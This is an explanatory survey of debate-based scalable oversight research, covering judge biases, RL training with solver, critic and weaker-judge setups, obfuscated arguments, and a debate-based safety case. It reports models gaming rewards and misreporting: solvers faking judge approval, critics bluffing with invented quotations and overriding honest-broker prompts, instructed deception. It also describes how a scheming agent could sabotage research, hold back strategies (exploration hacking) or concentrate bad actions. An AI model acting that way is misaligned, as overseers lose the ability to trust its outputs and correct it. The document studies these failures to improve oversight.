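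Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 was the only one of these judges that improved significantly. With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, while GPT-5.2 barely improved overall. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards their assigned beliefs, whether true or false. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy, with or without assigned beliefs.

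For three small open models, the team also tried giving the judge a demographic persona and adjusting the model's internal activity to resemble that of a persona. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy with any method, and average accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points. The method affected which losses were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.6% without an assigned belief, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 63.1% to 43.8% with a belief in its prompt (p < 0.01).

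The order of the arguments mattered even more for some of these models. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B scored slightly below chance after debate. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, so most of the apparent harm from debate was a bias toward the first argument. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study found the opposite bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which favored the second speaker when debaters took turns. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear bias in the 2026 study.

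Personas don't make a model a good substitute for a person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge. With these personas, it judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People judged 70.1% correctly, and GPT-4o without a persona judged 69.8% correctly. But GPT-4o with a persona agreed with the person it was imitating in only 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona did (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

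The result of a debate experiment with a single model judge can therefore depend on the choice of model, the order of the arguments or the wording of the prompt. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several judges, showing each debate in both orders and reporting accuracy separately for judges who start out right and those who start out wrong. Conclusions about human supervisors still require experiments with human judges. Developers who plan to train with a model judge should test it as they would use it, without a persona or an assigned belief.

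## Reinforcement learning with a solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model grades each attempt that another model makes at a task, and the grade serves as the reward. The main weakness of this method is reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward by exploiting grading mistakes instead of getting better at the task. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether a critic can prevent this when the judge is a weaker model.

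One model learned two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a math problem, and as the critic, it argued that a solution was wrong. The judge read both the solution and the critique but was not trained. The team knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

### The players and the reward

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The team trained on half of the problems and kept the other half for testing. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge.

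The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. Because the judge saw the whole problem, the debaters could have an advantage only through greater skill, and they had no such advantage when training began.

The solver and the critic each reasoned privately before writing text that the others could read. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes accepting the answer, and the critic received the rest, so six accepting votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, each side's best strategy is the same as in a zero-sum game. The critic received a penalty if it exceeded its word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.

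To train a turn, the program kept the earlier turns fixed, sampled several versions of that turn and played each debate to the end. This resembles the branching debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but the program used the results in a full reinforcement learning algorithm.

The team compared debate with two other training methods. In the baseline, there was no critic, and the judge read only the solver's solution. In the other, the solver was rewarded for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge-based reward could achieve.

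### A correlation that detects judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues treated the judge as a classifier and measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

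A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The team defined reward hacking as a fall in this score during training.

The following figures are invented. They assume 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| | Before hacking | Solver fools the judge | Critic fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 60 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
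| Solver's average reward | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 71% | 46% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In the second case, judge accuracy drops by only nine points, but the MCC drops by almost three quarters. The MCC also falls when the critic fools the judge, a failure that would look like strict judging from the solver's reward alone.

MCC could fall without any trickery. As a solver improves, its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, and an honest judge would then do worse too. Comparing training with and without a critic is therefore more informative than looking at either curve alone.

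### Two points at the peak

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

These figures are the solver's accuracy, not the judge's. Kenton and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

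Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, but this estimate is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run. If the true upper limit were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warned that this is overconfident because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

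The solver also surpassed the judge's level without a critic, rising from below 66.7% to 72.6%. Training with a weaker judge can evidently improve a stronger model quite a lot before hacking becomes dominant.

### Staying at the peak

Kenton and colleagues consider the two points less important than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak for the rest of training, and the judge's MCC took much longer to decline.

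Debate's practical advantage is larger than the difference between the peaks, because the team could find each run's peak only by checking the solver's answers against the answer key. A developer training a model to do open-ended research has no answer key. They would see only the rising reward, and if they took it as a sign of progress, they would train well past the best version of the model. They could therefore reach the baseline's 72.6% only by luck, whereas with debate they could stop at almost any late point and get close to 74.7%.

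Differences in training weaken this comparison. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will presumably also learn to hack more slowly. This can't easily explain the higher peak, but it could explain part of the delay in hacking. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would have been a useful control.

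The training showed no clear sign of returning to old strategies, a problem Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. The team checked for this by matching solvers from one point in training with critics from slightly earlier or later. Later critics beat the same solver more often until about a quarter of the way through training, and later solvers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither side improved consistently.

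### What the critic prevented

One problem from the baseline runs shows how a judge without a critic goes wrong. A boss gives a secretary nine letters in order during the day, placing each on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch.

The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and that letter 9 then arrives and is typed first. The judge accepted 128. But letter 9 might already have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be missing from it, giving k + 2 orders. Adding these up over all 128 combinations gives the correct answer, 704.

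A critic could have refuted this solution in one sentence, but the baseline had no critic. The solver had padded its answer with confident remarks, including fake approval from the judge and from an imaginary critic. Kenton and colleagues found such impersonation in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all solutions by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the solver's steps.

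With a real critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the task was to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The solver set a lower limit on one of the sums by requiring a cubic equation to have three positive solutions, but the condition it used was too weak. In under 100 words, the critic correctly pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the solver's limit, so the limit can't be reached. The solver's answer works out to about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so checking whether the number looked reasonable wouldn't have revealed the error.

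Hacking also generalized to new problems better than mathematical skill did. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, a solver rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on the ones it had practiced, while a solver rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

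Two simpler remedies failed. In the first, the judge picked the better of two solutions from the solver, which made hacking faster than in the baseline. Most of the benefit of debate in the NYU experiment came from letting the judge see a case for each answer, but the two sides there had to defend different answers. Two attempts by one solver may well share the same mistake or tricks. The second remedy made the solver write short numbered steps, and the solver's accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

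### The critic exploits the judge too

The positive result depends on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic began to write much longer texts and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long criticisms. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players.

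This is serious evidence against Irving and colleagues' hope that competition would bring out the truth by itself. Here it did so only after the experimenters noticed and blocked one particular exploit, which they could notice because they knew the correct answers. On a task where the answers aren't known, a critic that wins nearly every time might be fooling the judge, or the solver might be bad, and the developer would have to work out which.

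A 100-word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain subtle errors, which are the errors a weak judge most needs help with. The limits also did not stop the exploitation entirely. Even in the successful runs, the critic learned to complain about harmless ambiguities in the wording of problems and to use emphatic formatting and language, more so with a 150-word limit than with shorter ones. These tactics rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, which is presumably why the solver could still learn.

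In most of the runs, the critic's prompt instructed it to be an honest broker, to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but almost never did by the end, when it behaved the same as a critic prompted to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Training rewarded the critic only for rejections, and this overrode the prompt's instructions.

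In principle, Kenton and colleagues are not very troubled by a critic that lies, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training. The lies don't matter as long as the solver still has an incentive to answer correctly. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that the critic fell short of this ideal, and that its hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

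A further experiment suggests that the bottleneck was the judge rather than the critic's knowledge. The team froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. In their 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro had similarly failed to use correct refutations of faulty logic.

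It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues call joint training essential because, in preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline, though they give few details of those runs. But Arcadia Alignment found that with best-of-N, an ordinary prompted critic gave nearly all of the benefit. Unlike best-of-N, training lets the solver learn what a fixed critic misses, which would favor Kenton and colleagues' view.

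### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge even faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing the solver close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply had made no difference, probably because that judge was already working well.

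This is one of the few results in which an extra round clearly helped. In the reading experiments, rebuttals added little or nothing. The transcripts show, however, that the critic facing the weakened judge relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and that the solver's replies became just as aggressive. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read a reply. Perhaps the reply only had to counter the bluff for the judge to go back to the solution itself.

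The weakened judge may have been hacked quickly because of its own low ability or because of the gap in ability between it and the solver. Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training small solvers on school math, without critics, in 12 combinations of solver and judge. Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones before training ended up less thoroughly fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). Two planned comparisons gave evidence against the idea that the gap determines the speed of hacking, but 12 combinations were too few to settle the question, and only one judge was smaller than its solver.

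Even Wang's best judges accepted some obvious mistakes. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have caught the error by redoing that one sum.

### Models told to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to deceive the judge by working out the correct answer in private, then hiding a single error that would lead to a different answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was wrong.

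At first the solver followed the instruction to give wrong answers, but clumsily. It jumped to answers that its steps didn't support, and in one case it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems instead. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with the normal prompt.

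This happened because the solver earned more reward when the judge accepted its answer, and a correct answer was easier to defend than a deliberate error. But the solver also stopped following the instruction when it had no critic, so this part of the result isn't evidence for debate. As in the main experiment, debate contributed a higher peak and a judge that stayed reliable for longer.

The misleading critic continued to invent errors during training, because for most solutions its instruction and its reward both favored doing so, and the weakened judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with a normal critic.

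Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehavior to future work. An instruction to give wrong answers lowers the solver's reward on every problem, so training consistently discourages the solver from following it. A model with dishonest aims of its own could give correct answers throughout training, earn the reward and keep its aims. Training overrides good instructions as readily as bad ones when following them lowers reward, as happened with the honest-broker prompt.

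### A similar experiment with more hacking

At about the same time, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment of the same kind, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. A second set of runs used the debaters' own model as the judge. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, which is more than three times as many as Michael and colleagues' human debaters held in six months.

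With the weaker judge, training with a critic raised the solver's accuracy more than training without one, but less than training with the correct answers as the reward. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. So far, this agrees with the Google DeepMind result.

The judge, however, became less accurate. In the four-turn version, where the critic spoke last, the weaker judge's agreement with the correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver in its first turn, then reversed its position in its last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The stronger judge's verdicts were almost perfect at the start, but they also got worse, though more slowly.

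The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected its correct answers. This is possible because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that receive more reward than the average. Suppose half of the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125, so a correct attempt still receives 0.075 more than average and a wrong one 0.075 less. As with assigned consultancy, the training signal depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates. Had the judge accepted 80% and 30%, the margin would have been 0.25 in each direction, so hacking weakens the signal without reversing it. If the critic gets the judge to reject everything, the solver has nothing to learn from, which may be what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

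Wells and colleagues caution that their curves come from a single random seed and that they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the version without a critic.

### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that Wells and colleagues' task was too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, and Kenton's team thinks this led Wells's team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver in Kenton's team's own experiment still had mathematics to learn. The explanation is plausible because when nearly every solution is correct, a critic finds few real errors and can otherwise win only by bluffing.

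Wells and colleagues attribute the problem to the rules of the game, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, even when the solution was correct, and always spoke last. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks. But in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic also spoke last and was rewarded only for rejections, and the judge stayed fairly reliable.

The word limit is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. Wells and colleagues let their critic write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the 50 to 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic also learned to exploit the judge, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. But the teams also used different models, problems and training methods, so confirming this explanation would require a run that changed only the word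 limit in Wells and colleagues' setup.

Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether fixes of this kind, which include word limits, would together produce a reliable protocol or whether each would just allow a subtler exploit.

### A critic in place of an assigned side

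The 2023 and 2024 experiments that assigned debaters a side, including the training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and at NYU, needed questions with known answers. Because the answers were fixed before the debate began, arguing couldn't improve them, and researchers could only test whether the judge picked the correct one.

With a solver and a critic, the solver chooses its own answer, so it never has to defend something it believes to be false, and training can change how often it is right. Wells and colleagues consider this essential, citing the 2018 proposal's principle that nobody should have to lie. They had also tried letting both debaters propose solutions freely, but the two often wrote essentially the same one and then agreed or argued about trivia.

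The critic is not assigned an answer, but it has to argue against the solver's. Once the solver is right three quarters of the time, in three quarters of its debates the critic can win only by misleading the judge. The design therefore moves the pressure to lie from the solver to the critic. This is an improvement if the developer keeps only the solver, but it also helps explain why critics in both experiments became so good at bluffing.

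The design clearly meets the first of the five demands, since reinforcement learning optimized both players to win. It meets the second in an unusual way, because the solver's reward encouraged it to make wrong answers as convincing as right ones even though nobody assigned it a falsehood. The critic had the same incentive to make false objections convincing. It is unknown whether either came close to the best possible deception.

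The experiment only modestly meets the third requirement, a debater more capable than the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems and the trained solver about 75%, and both come from the same model family. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that untrained critics help only when they are better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and in this experiment the critic had to develop that advantage during training.

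These experiments meet the fourth demand better than any others so far. Nobody scripted the solver's impersonations or the critic's reversals; the models learned these strategies because they were rewarded. But word limits rule out some strategies in advance, and a critic that stops improving early may not have found the strongest ones.

The fifth demand remains unmet. In the baseline, the solver learned misleading habits without being prompted to, and training with the critic prevented them. But that training began with a model that had no known intention to deceive. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. A first step towards testing this would be to start debate training with a solver that has already learned to hack, and see whether a critic can undo that behavior.

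## Obfuscated arguments and the assumptions of a safety case

The tricks that models learned in these training runs were crude, and a more careful judge could probably have seen through most of them. An obfuscated argument is harder to counter because the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the flawed step to show the judge.

### Physics debates with a hidden error

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, describe experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were attentive but probably couldn't solve the harder problems being debated.

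Dishonest debaters cheated in several ways, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some avoided precise answers, so the team made both sides state explicit claims and debate one of them in the next round. A debater could also use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the team let the opponent question one of that debater's teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But the team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

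To build an obfuscated argument, a debater defending a wrong answer picks a related statement that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the statement is true and that the answer follows from it, then supports each part in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument rests on many statements that sound reasonable, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

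Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. But they told a reader that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion.

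### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a debater argues for a false claim in 100 plausible steps. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. An opponent who has to name the wrong step can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

The judge can't rely on the opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument with 100 steps. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either. The last column below is for a judge who starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be flawed as not.

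| Steps checked, all correct | Chance that a flawed argument passes | Chance that this argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 90 | 10% | 9.1% |

A dishonest debater can use formal logic to build such an argument without knowing where the error is. Let F be the false claim, and let A be any statement whose truth neither debater knows. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the error is in "A implies F", and if A is false, the error is in "A". The debater can then use another unknown statement, B, to split "A" into "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting every step this way doubles the number of steps, so seven rounds turn the original claim into 128 steps with one error.

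The same thing can happen in the prime-counting game if Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on debate only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. In complexity terms, this shrinks the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, where one side writes out a full proof and an efficient judge checks it using some randomness. If the proof is that short, the debaters could write it all down and have a model check every step. This isn't possible for harder questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument an AI can check may be short while the version a person can check is far too long to write out.

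### Why stories leave little room for it

Debates about a story are poorly suited to studying obfuscated arguments. One checked quotation can often settle the question, so the honest debater may not need to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. A 150-word speech is also too short for an argument with 100 steps.

The optimized debaters and critics learned simpler tricks than obfuscation, such as repetition, invented quotations, fake approval and baseless objections. The closest thing to obfuscation was the solver that Kenton and colleagues told to hide one error in a math solution, but it was supposed to plant the error itself, so it would have known where the error was. Some debaters may still have used obfuscation, which would be hard to recognize in a transcript because it looks like a long honest argument.

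Math leaves more room for obfuscation than stories do, and the rules of Kenton and colleagues' experiment could make obfuscated arguments harder to answer. The critic was limited to 150 words. The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, and showing a flaw in the reasoning didn't settle that, so the judge or critic might have to solve the problem independently. This would defeat an obfuscated argument without locating its flaw, but only on problems they can solve.

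*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes among its open questions for experiments whether obfuscated arguments emerge. It notes that most earlier experiments used simple protocols that split claims into few layers of subclaims.

### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the error. Their protocol works as follows:

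1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. These estimates allow for one wrong step, so they don't establish Alice's conclusion. To win, she would have to point to a step where Bob's estimate is off by more than a trivial amount, but she doesn't know where the error is either.

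But Bob can give the same estimates when all 100 steps are correct. Alice can then show only that each estimate is one point too low, which isn't enough to defend her argument. The protocol therefore works only for true claims that have a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI writing a large piece of software. If the AI provides many overlapping tests, Bob can doubt each of them a little and the tests as a whole will still support the code.

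An honest Alice with a stable argument can provably beat any Bob. An honest Bob can also provably beat a dishonest Alice on average, even if her argument is unstable, without using much more computation than she does. When arguments are unstable, the protocol may reject true claims, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The theory is still changing. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

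### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

A follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. After Alice splits her claim, Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate next.

For example, suppose both sides agree that a statistical method is justified if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the method isn't justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false example. In ten independent tries, he has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

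If Alice says that only 50 papers support the method, a single false example would overturn her claim, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 2%. The protocol lets him object that the claim is too sensitive. He could make the same objection to the 100-step argument, which fails if a single step is wrong.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. If Bob samples well, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ in each layer, and at least

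1/ρᵈ

in a debate with d layers. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is about 4. With three such layers, Bob succeeds at least once in 64 debates, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking every branch would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments.

This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them.

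Much therefore depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, and the physics debates give some reason to doubt that many do. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two arguments for correct answers and already had around 30 subclaims. The probabilities the two sides gave the final subclaims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side. Physicists may know the answer from experience, but someone without that experience needs a long and delicate argument.

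### A safety case built on debate

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for research. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, sends back a paper and is then reset. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

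The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers to only a small share of questions.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the model.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the answers are correct. They don't think current techniques are good enough to support a strong version of this argument. They aim to identify the missing evidence, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

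### Whether good play means correct answers

The claim that good players give correct answers is hard to test because nobody can check the answers to the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every endpoint. A debate is supposed to reach the same result by following a single path through those arguments.

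Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this shortcut. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the protocol avoids them, and they based their safety case sketch on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. Researchers could test the shortcut on problems with known answers that are small enough to expand every branch. They would also need to train debaters on problems with long arguments, where an obfuscated argument could win, and see whether the debaters discover one.

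Even the exhaustive process could be wrong. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may not break down into steps a judge can check. A debater could also use a term in different senses across subclaims, so that each looks right by itself. Cross-examination should catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The judges' mistakes are probably a more immediate problem. Random mistakes tend to cancel out during training, but systematic ones don't. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of questions, all of the same kind. If a dishonest debater can steer any dispute towards a question of that kind, the judge's 99% accuracy won't stop it from winning.

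In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument about the debate protocol and human judges' blind spots. For the same reason, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally answer from those that trained debaters would lead them to. The error rate measured on ordinary questions may be far lower than the rate on questions that arise in debates.

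In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can exploit such weaknesses. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate without having read the story. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. The team had selected these manipulations by testing them on six language models.

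The manipulations moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues applied them equally often to the correct and incorrect sides, so this figure measures persuasion, not a loss of accuracy. None of the four manipulations had a significant effect by itself. Only one side used them in any debate, but two trained debaters might both learn them, and the effects could partly cancel. The team left the opponent's speeches unchanged when it added the manipulations, so the study can't show whether a direct reply would have weakened them.

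Voudouris suggests using juries, but warns that they help only if the jurors' mistakes are relatively independent. Three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 78% of the time. If a question misleads people so that each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and the jury is worse than a single judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some evidence for both possibilities. With human votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No group method significantly improved accuracy for model judges. In seven-judge panels of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels combined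 different models with different personas, so either could explain the improvement.

To support this part of the safety case, researchers would have to train debaters to win against human judges and then measure accuracy on the questions those debaters choose to raise. They could do this in mathematics or programming, where they know the answers, but the judges might have different blind spots in other fields.

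### Whether training finds the best play

Buhl and colleagues would look for evidence that further training brings little improvement, but a model can stop improving before it has found the best strategy. Kenton and colleagues can't explain why accuracy in their debate runs levelled off below the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. They also compared solvers and critics from different points in training, but these had all learned against each other. A stricter test would freeze the solver and train a new critic against it for a long time, to see whether the new critic finds a weakness the original missed.

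Another problem is exploration hacking, in which a scheming model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a debater might be able to make an excellent counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would then level off, just as it would if the debater could not improve any further.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably, and call it a major gap in their argument. They suggest continuing to train Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that Alice wasn't holding back, although the test could miss the problem if Bob were holding back too. They also suggest sampling many arguments from a more trusted model to estimate how much reward is available.

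Researchers could test such checks by training a model to withhold strong arguments and seeing whether the checks detect it. Prompting the model to withhold them would be a weaker test, because a model's training can override the prompt, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' misleading solver.

### Whether the company can tolerate some errors

To keep the error rate low after training, Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates about the agent's answers and actions, and retrain it regularly. If one decision can do at most ρ units of damage (a different ρ from Li and colleagues' measure) and the agent makes k decisions between updates, the damage before the next update is at most ρk. This is acceptable only if no single decision can cause a disaster. An experiment could suddenly change the agent's tasks and measure how many errors it makes before retraining brings the error rate back down.

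The error rate also has to be low enough to prevent sabotage. Suppose a project involves 200 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a project is about 1 in 25,000. But over 100 projects, the same average allows 200 bad actions, and a scheming model could concentrate them in one project. Resetting the data center is meant to prevent coordination between projects, and teams acting as saboteurs could test how few bad actions they need and whether the safeguards catch them.

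Buhl and colleagues also propose having a checking model debate each finished paper several times and using the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently has a 10% chance of missing a false claim, the chance that three debates all miss it is 1 in 1,000. But if the debates all tend to miss the same false claims, the chance stays close to 10% however many are run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases, including this one, for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case covers a system's whole life and focuses on reducing possible harms. The criticism applies to the tolerance for errors, because retraining could make the agent more capable and let it do more damage with fewer actions.

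### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

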